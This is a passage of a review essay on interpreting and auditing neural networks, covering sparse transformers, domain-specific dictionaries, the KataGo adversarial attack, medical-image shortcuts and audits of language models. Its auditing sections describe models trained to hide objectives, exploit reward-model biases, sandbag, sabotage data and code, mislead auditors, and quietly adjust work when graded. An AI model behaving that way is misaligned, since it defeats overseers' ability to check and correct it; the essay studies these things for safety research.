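With clean neurons, explanations of individual predictions became short. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gave "eat" a probability of 98%. When the researchers switched off all but 11 feed-forward neurons, the network still gave "eat" about 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12.

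### Trading capability for simpler circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead of the number of active neurons. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of places, so training favors keeping concepts apart.

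The OpenAI researchers trained these networks only on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the network frozen at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in these circuits. Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

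Both kinds of network specialized in Python and were about equally capable, so neither breadth nor capability can explain why one was less tangled than the other. The difference comes from how the developers trained them. An ordinary specialist can be far more tangled than its task requires.

The effect of size depended on whether the researchers counted all the weights or only the nonzero ones. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be nonzero, the circuits got simpler but the network predicted code less well. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both interpretability and performance, so larger networks are not always harder to interpret. The wider network has the same number of connections to trace, but each neuron has fewer of them.

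Such simplicity can make a network's errors predictable, as one circuit shows. The circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the network correctly treats the list as nested. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the network wrongly treats it as flat.

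The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. They also caused an error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit explanation is much closer to what an auditor needs than a readable feature is, because the researchers could use it to identify inputs on which the model would fail.

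The researchers examined three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose them partly because they looked simple. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The researchers acknowledge that freezing the rest of the network at its average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit describes what the network really does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites a LessWrong post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

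The larger obstacle is that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. The researchers also couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect networks like these to match the most capable models. These limits would matter less for a specialist model with a modest task, whose developer might accept the extra computation in exchange for a network that people can check.

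### Narrowing the data instead of the model

Researchers can also leave a general model as it is and study it on only one subject. A sparse autoencoder has a limited number of dictionary entries, and training on broad text uses them up on common patterns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them.

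O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained dictionaries on activations from two Gemma-2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in activations than Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the same models trained on broad text. A linear formula could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests that the medical dictionaries missed fewer simple features.

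The features differed most clearly in what they were about. Examples from a medical dictionary included infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while examples from Gemma Scope, the broad dictionary, included the word "often" and forms of the verb "get". Both kinds can be easy to name, since the Gemma Scope examples had naming scores of 0.91 to 0.99, about as high as the medical ones. But a doctor checking the model would have little use for a feature for "often".

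Some of the advantage may come from the format of the text. The researchers put every question into the same layout so that the dictionary wouldn't waste entries on structure, and repetitive text is probably easier to reconstruct. Their dictionaries still left errors, and nobody has a complete list of the medical concepts in Gemma to compare them with. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires.

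Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, had a better control. They trained one copy of a general dictionary for a Gemma model further on physics text, which they found by searching a large web collection for passages similar to a small physics sample. They trained another copy further on the whole collection. With the same number of active features, the physics copy preserved more of the model's ability to predict physics text, and its features covered more of the rare physics words. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the gain.

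For rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues also changed what the training minimises. If $L_i$ is the dictionary's error on passage $i$, they replaced the average error over $N$ passages with

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

where a larger $t$ gives more weight to the passages with the largest errors. For four passages with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The new measure is about 3.7 when $t$ is 1 and 4.7 when $t$ is 5, so training concentrates on the passage that the dictionary handles worst. The resulting dictionaries detected more rare concepts but allowed less precise control over each one. An auditor looking for an unusual flaw would probably accept that exchange.

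One test of specialised dictionaries used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses from examples of only male professors and female nurses, and so had picked up gender as a shortcut. Using the dictionaries to delete gender-related features raised accuracy for the worst-affected group by 12.5%. However, the procedure used examples that separated gender from profession to choose which features to delete, and someone who didn't already suspect a gender bias wouldn't have known to collect them.

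The general model's internals stayed the same in all these experiments, so the gain came from asking a narrower question. This weakens the case for building specialists to make models easier to understand, because an auditor who only cares about medical answers can get some of the benefit by studying a general model on medical text. The choice of text matters. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on ordinary web text had no features for a chatbot's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chats had them.

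But a narrow dictionary reveals little about how the model behaves outside the dictionary's domain, and the model may receive any input. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained dictionaries on medical text for a search system and also tested them on other collections. The dictionaries improved search in the collection they were trained on. Performance fell somewhat on other collections, but less than in comparable systems without dictionaries. By contrast, users of a true specialist can refuse inputs from outside its domain without losing anything they wanted.

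### Cutting a specialist out of a general network

Few developers train specialists from scratch. One reason may be that some narrow tasks are hard to learn without broader training data. In a parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned to tell whether 16 bits contained an odd number of ones only when the training data also included the four-bit subtasks.

In this kind of task, a rule that uses 15 of the 16 bits is correct only half the time, the same as guessing, so the network gets no signal that it is close. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of the 64 in each input, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the subtasks only has to combine four answers. The researchers suggest that the first hidden layer works out the subtasks and the second combines them. In line with this, networks with one hidden layer learned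 the compound task less often than networks with two (19 of 40, compared with 27 of 40) and took longer.

Where a domain works like this, developers may have to train a broad network and then prune it. Michaud and colleagues did this with their networks trained on two compound tasks. They scored every neuron by how much deleting it changed the error on the task they wanted to keep, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and briefly retrained the network to repair the damage. Ability on the unwanted task often came back. The retraining was too short for a network to learn a compound task from scratch, so that ability must have survived the pruning.

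The reliable remedy was the extra training with a penalty on unneeded neurons, which has the form

$$R = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron, so the penalty adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. It pulls a neuron's weights towards zero with the same strength however small they get, whereas the pull of ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared lengths, fades as the weights shrink. The penalty therefore removes whole neurons that are unnecessary for the wanted task.

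They also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to predict only Python code. For a given amount of training data, this worked better than training a new network or distilling one from a larger model. But after some repair training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python. If the model had kept its Python skills in particular neurons, random deletion should have done worse. The researchers didn't test what else the smaller model could still do.

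An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a specialist made this way has lost its parent's unwanted abilities, since a little training may recover them. The penalty that untangled the toy networks slightly worsened Llama's predictions, and Michaud and colleagues found it more efficient to prune first and repair afterwards. A developer who only wants a cheap specialist therefore has a reason to skip the penalty, even though it would help the auditor.

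### Varying breadth alone

None of these studies changes a network's breadth while keeping its design, size and skill the same. The closest comparison is between two image networks in Zimmermann and colleagues' first study. ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and a second network with the same basic design was trained on 400 million more varied, captioned pictures. The second network was no easier to interpret overall, though units in its later layers seemed easier to understand and those in its early layers harder. Breadth is only one possible reason, because the second network also had far more training pictures and a different training goal.

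Gao and colleagues' 20 Python tasks could provide a cleaner comparison. Researchers could train several ordinary networks of the same design, one on Python alone and the others on Python mixed with increasing amounts of other text, until all of them predicted Python equally well. If breadth makes networks harder to interpret, the circuits for these tasks should grow as the mixture gets broader. If the circuits stay the same size, Python specialists are no easier to interpret on those tasks, though the broader networks would still have more behaviour to check.

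Matching the networks' skill would be the hard part, because the broader ones may never predict Python as well as the specialist. In a domain like Michaud and colleagues' 16-bit task, the specialist might instead fail to match the broader networks.

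## Have audits of specialist models found their flaws?

KataGo, the Go program whose stone patterns Zhou and colleagues tried to list, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that amateurs can beat, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo. Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

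### A blind spot in KataGo

In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program, or adversary, gets KataGo to build a large group in a closed loop, then surrounds and captures it. In one game, KataGo could have saved its loop at any time before move 189 with replies that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% for most of these games, and often detected the danger just one move before the capture.

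The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the parameters. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier adversary had used a simpler trick against KataGo playing without search, getting it to pass too soon and lose under the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, the next adversary found the attack that uses loops.

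Extra search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. David Wu, who developed KataGo, estimated in a forum discussion that large loops of the dangerous kind occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, an auditor would have to watch about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing one. When KataGo plays itself, its opponent has the same weakness and may well not attack the loop. The adversary avoided both problems because its training rewarded it for steering games towards KataGo's mistakes.

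### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo began training on a few games that started from positions with loops, at first about 0.08% of the total. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win when KataGo used even a modest amount of search. But after more training against the repaired version, the adversary won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing loops.

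Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives. The first alternative was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go engine built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. The table shows how often each engine lost to an adversary trained against it.

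| Engine | Positions searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer engine | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't rank the engines exactly. The repairs made attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but a new one that was not part of those rounds won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move and 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent.

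Most of the successful attacks still used loops, which differed in size or in the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variants about equally well. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary exploiting this flaw won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move.

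*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% in a test using 24 games from the original study. But those games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, not the mixed network. Several of KataGo's repairs had also stopped old attacks, then failed once someone trained a new adversary against them.

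### Has inspection explained the error?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the loop was complete in one and broken in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the activations for each pair. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel has one activation for every point on the board. In layer 26, two channels differed across the whole board. The same two channels stood out when they compared KataGo before and after it trained on loops. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

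This shows where the error becomes visible, but not how it arises. Smaller differences between the old and new versions of KataGo appeared several layers earlier, so the two channels may only pass on a mistake made elsewhere. The researchers suggested the channels as a target for further study and possible interventions. Inspection had revealed more about the puzzles Leela got wrong. It showed that the network found the right move midway through its computation, and what displaced that move.

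Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. In a line of stones with three liberties, the last stone receives the correct total. In a loop, the count can go round again and reach six, then nine, so a group three moves from capture looks safe. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, but loops are so rare that it gains little by learning to do so. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right but had no direct evidence for it from inside the network.

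Wu had argued that convolutional layers encourage such a method because they pass information from neighbour to neighbour. In a transformer, any point can receive information from any other in a single layer. The transformer engine was still vulnerable, which counts against this part of the explanation. It could still have learned a faulty counting rule, since its training games probably contained few loops too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

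Haoxing Du, who had studied another Go engine's network, wrote in the same forum discussion as Wu that a rough explanation was probably not hard to find. She added that a group working on a related counting problem hadn't got very far. The audit of KataGo succeeded because a program searched for losing positions, and researchers looked inside the network only after they knew what was wrong.

### Shortcuts in medical images

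Explanation methods had more success with medical images. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used such methods and found that the networks relied on differences in the images that had nothing to do with disease. They also found that the networks failed at new hospitals.

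The data made shortcuts easy to learn. If most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital. It might use the way patients stand or the text printed on the image, both of which *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists as common shortcuts. That paper adds that collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, perhaps because the new images can contain the same shortcut. For a similar reason, DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good result on data from elsewhere is not enough to show that a network relies on the lungs.

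Researchers can also check the data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a sharpness detector can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest, a diagnostic network could also use sharpness to tell them apart. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Like probes, the detectors can find only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

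DeGrave later worked with dermatologists on an audit, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, of five networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. A generative model altered each photograph until the network changed its answer, and dermatologists described what was different. The networks relied partly on patterns of pigment that dermatologists use too, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This is one of the clearest cases in which expert vocabulary helped an audit, because the dermatologists could say which of the changes that affected the networks ought to matter.

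That approach depends on experts being able to see the cue. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other scans, using cues that experts could not identify. A diagnostic network could therefore use race as a shortcut without a radiologist noticing anything odd in the images. Auditors can still find the harm by comparing the network's error rates between groups, but that comparison won't identify the cue.

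A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found a weaker effect. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably detecting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. The study shows how testing at a second institution can help distinguish signals that hold across institutions from local ones. It doesn't settle what the X-ray networks use, because heart ultrasound videos contain different information.

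### Auditing models that can answer questions

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and can often read the reasoning it wrote out first. KataGo gives no such explanations. The closest it comes is its estimate of its own chances of winning, which was badly wrong in the positions that mattered.

Anthropic tested how well auditors could use these advantages. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Amodei, describing what appears to be the same exercise, writes that several teams found the problem, some of them with useful help from interpretability tools. That is a success, but it doesn't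 establish that those teams needed the tools. The exercise also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no harmless models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team fine-tuned five models. Some performed below their ability under certain conditions, as a model hiding its capabilities might, and the others did not have this flaw. Auditors questioned the models, examined their activations and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the underperforming ones.

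Questioning a model is least useful when it has learned to conceal its flaw. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, shows how developers can train a model to do this. Its instructions for rewriting a model's answers are to remove anything that hints at the hidden behaviour, even if the reply becomes slightly off-topic. A model trained on these answers would give a bland and misleading reply to an auditor who asked about its flaw.

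Auditors also have more situations to check in a general model. For another blind test, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models misbehaved during internal use at Anthropic but generally not elsewhere, so an auditor who only held ordinary conversations with them could easily miss the sabotage. KataGo's flaw was rare too, but it could only be reached through legal moves on one board, so a program could search for it automatically.

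### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a general model on a narrow subject can leave traces that are easy to detect in the model's internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned language models. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, and one had come to favour cats after training only on lists of numbers.

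The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of passages. Differences specific to one passage mostly cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning added to every passage. The researchers translated the resulting vector into words with a method that finds the tokens a vector represents. They also scaled the vector up and added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. When they did this with the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

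To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to a second language model, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A grader scored its descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant it had identified the broad purpose. For comparison, another investigator could only send prompts to the fine-tuned models.

| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
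|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Examining activations therefore worked much better than questioning the models, but it usually revealed the subject of the training rather than the details. An investigator who finds that a model was trained on cake recipes still has to find out which baking facts are false, and most of the descriptions didn't identify them.

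The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples concern the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues replaced the activations along this direction with those of the original model, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested also got slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

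Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average score was at most 2 in every setting tested. In some cases, mixing also made the false facts harder for the model to learn. General training to act as a chat assistant left little or no trace, and more realistic training on a specialised subject left a partial one. A developer who wants a specialist that still handles ordinary text well has good reason to mix the data, and might erase the trace unintentionally.

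The method also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. The researchers warn that tests on narrowly fine-tuned models may make interpretability look better than it would on models with more varied training. Auditors may still miss a flaw planted by fine-tuning, since the red team in Taylor and colleagues' exercise also used fine-tuning.

### Inspection before a frontier model's release

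Developers now use interpretability when they assess frontier models before release. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests on the model, includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through an unfinished version of the model. The autoencoder's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers then estimated which features had influenced particular outputs, to see why the model behaved as it did.

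In behavioural tests, Anthropic found the next model, Claude Mythos 5, roughly comparable to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Interpretability tools also showed that the model often recognised it was being graded but rarely wrote this down, according to a summary of the system card by Digital Applied (2026). Its activations indicated this recognition in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where a model is likely to try to game the grader. The recognition affected how the model presented its work, for example by adding hedges, but not the code.

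Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed nearly all of this, so the finding is better evidence for interpretability than a list of named features. But it is also hard to check. Any Go player can confirm that KataGo has blundered when the adversary captures a loop of stones. Judging whether a pattern of activations amounts to an awareness of being graded depends on how well the tools work, and the model's own answer can't settle it.

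Inspection also hasn't replaced learning from incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in earlier assessments. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### How much a bounded task helps

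In several of these audits, a second network helped find the specialist's flaw. One played Go against KataGo, another altered photographs of skin, and others looked for shortcuts in X-rays. This method works well when a computer can check whether the search has succeeded. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the second network can learn from a huge number of games without a person judging any of them.

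Medical images have a fixed format, but unlike Go, they have no rules that determine whether an answer is right. A computer can detect when changing a photograph changes a classifier's diagnosis, but a dermatologist has to judge whether the change should have mattered, and checking the diagnosis itself requires a biopsy or a later scan. A medical classifier is therefore harder to audit than a Go engine, even though both are specialists. Some work by general models, such as a computer program with a complete set of tests, is easier to check than either.

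Audits take longer when a specialist model can't describe how it works. If KataGo could have described how it judged whether a group was safe, someone might have tested loops of stones sooner, though its description could also have been wrong. Dermatologists had to put into words what the skin classifiers were doing, and even experts couldn't describe the race cues in X-rays.

A bounded task also makes some flaws easier to repair. Go engines often misjudge ladders, which are long zigzag chases that beginners learn early. KataGo's developer solved this by adding an ordinary program that calculates ladders exactly and gives the network the result. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can do this only for known flaws.

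## Do findings from specialist models carry over to frontier language models?

Much of the interest in auditing neural networks comes from concern about frontier language models, so results from chess engines and protein models matter more if they carry over. Researchers might be able to reuse methods developed on these specialist models, learn general facts about how networks store information, or even find the same circuits in a language model. So far, methods have carried over most successfully and circuits least.

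### Scaling up the methods

Sparse autoencoders came to language models from signal processing, not from work on game engines. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of words and concepts. They then discovered, in parallel with others, that sparse autoencoders could separate them. By 2024 they had extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

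In April 2024, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind named scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to individual answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which the model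 uses alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the tracing for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warn that finding no problem with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Few studies test the same method on both game-playing networks and language models. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tests one change to autoencoder training in both. A network's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every move or word, amplifies some directions far more than others. If it amplifies one direction 100 times as much as another, an error of the same size in that direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores. Xiao and Wilson removed this amplification before training the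 autoencoders. In the game-playing networks, the change improved the average reconstruction of the move scores. In three language models, it made the reconstructed word scores less accurate in 17 of 18 settings, although it made the reconstructed activations more accurate in all 18. Some of these differences shrink with longer training. Still, an improvement found on game-playing networks needs to be tested again on language models.

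### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionaries help with a task that researchers can score. They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no examples, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes on two language models. They then compared picking the best of several ordinary kinds of probe with picking the best from a pool that also included probes built on dictionary features.

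When data was plentiful and balanced, the second researcher would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance. Dictionaries also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the researchers' earlier ones.

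Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar problems in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on requests disguised in ways the probes had not seen. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single dictionary feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new disguises. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the dictionary had probably discarded relevant information. The team decided to do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several.

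These tests favour probes in one respect, because someone had already collected labelled examples of the concept. An auditor looking for an unsuspected flaw has no such examples. Dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw of this kind in their training data. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in ending with brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. But the team thought it could probably have found the problem without dictionaries, and Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in their own data about as well with simpler methods as with dictionaries.

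Researchers had already found this kind of gap in a specialist model in 2024, when labelled probes decoded board states from Karvonen and colleagues' chess model better than the best dictionary did. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports the same pattern on artificial data with known features, where the best dictionary scored about 0.88 and probes averaged 0.974. This gap is probably the clearest example of a problem that was found in a board-game model before it was found in language models.

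Researchers have since questioned the tests themselves. Chanin found that the longer dictionaries train, the worse they score on two standard tests. Many of the other tests can't reliably compare similar dictionaries, because a different random seed can change which one scores higher. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data raised the score for naming features from 0.69 to 0.78, but the score for predicting concepts from one feature fell from 0.71 to 0.68. As with the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, it is hard to tell whether the dictionaries or the tests are at fault.

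The evidence against dictionaries still stands despite the doubts about benchmarks, because the test that Chanin found most reliable is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, on which dictionaries failed to beat ordinary probes. Anthropic nevertheless used a sparse autoencoder in its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A company can reasonably use one to look for unexpected features, as long as it also uses probes for the problems it can name.

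### Are concepts stored as directions?

Singh and colleagues recount that linear probes could recover the board state from Othello-GPT. The near-perfect probes for harmful requests show that a simple direction can also be enough to detect a much vaguer concept in a language model. This doesn't prove that the model has a single feature for harmful intent, since a probe may combine many related features.

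Elhage and colleagues had already built their 2022 toy models on the idea that networks store features linearly, so researchers did not need Othello to suggest it. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), researchers who had studied Othello-GPT suspected that language models often store knowledge this way because matrix multiplication makes linear features easy for each neuron to extract. That reason applies to any network built from matrices, whatever its subject. Othello was useful as a test that the idea could fail, and for a time the idea seemed to have failed it.

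Some concepts take more than one direction to represent. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. Researchers had already found circles in small specialist networks trained on modular addition, although a circle is an obvious way to represent anything that repeats.

### Planning a rhyme

By early 2025, researchers had found look-ahead in Leela's chess network and plans in a network that plays Sokoban. Lindsey and colleagues cite both results, yet they expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, choosing the last word of a line only when it reached that word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

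When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the rabbit poem, these changes worked only when made at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

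Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, pointed out that this evidence consisted of a few examples from one private model. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using a much simpler method. To change a rhyme from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they averaged the activations near the end of lines of each kind and took the difference:

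$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

They then added $s$ to the activations at a single position, before the model began the second line. Without steering, a Gemma model followed a first line ending in "wing" with a second line ending in "sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

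To check for planning without steering, the researchers hid the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, because the rest of the line already made such a word likely. This held for every model, including those with 1 billion parameters. Researchers could therefore detect planning with simple averages, but only after using the transcoder to learn what to look for and where.

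The chess results are consistent with these findings but didn't predict them. Looking ahead helps a chess network choose better moves, but a language model is trained to predict the next word, and it was not obvious that this training would lead to planning. The mechanisms also differ. Leela's network passes information about future moves between squares while choosing one move, whereas Claude stores possible rhymes at the line break and uses them over many later words. Knowing the chess mechanism in detail would have given a researcher a reason to look for planning in a language model, but would not have shown how the model does it.

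### The clock algorithm in larger models

Modular addition provides the best evidence that a circuit can recur. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. The models represent a number $a$ as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]$$

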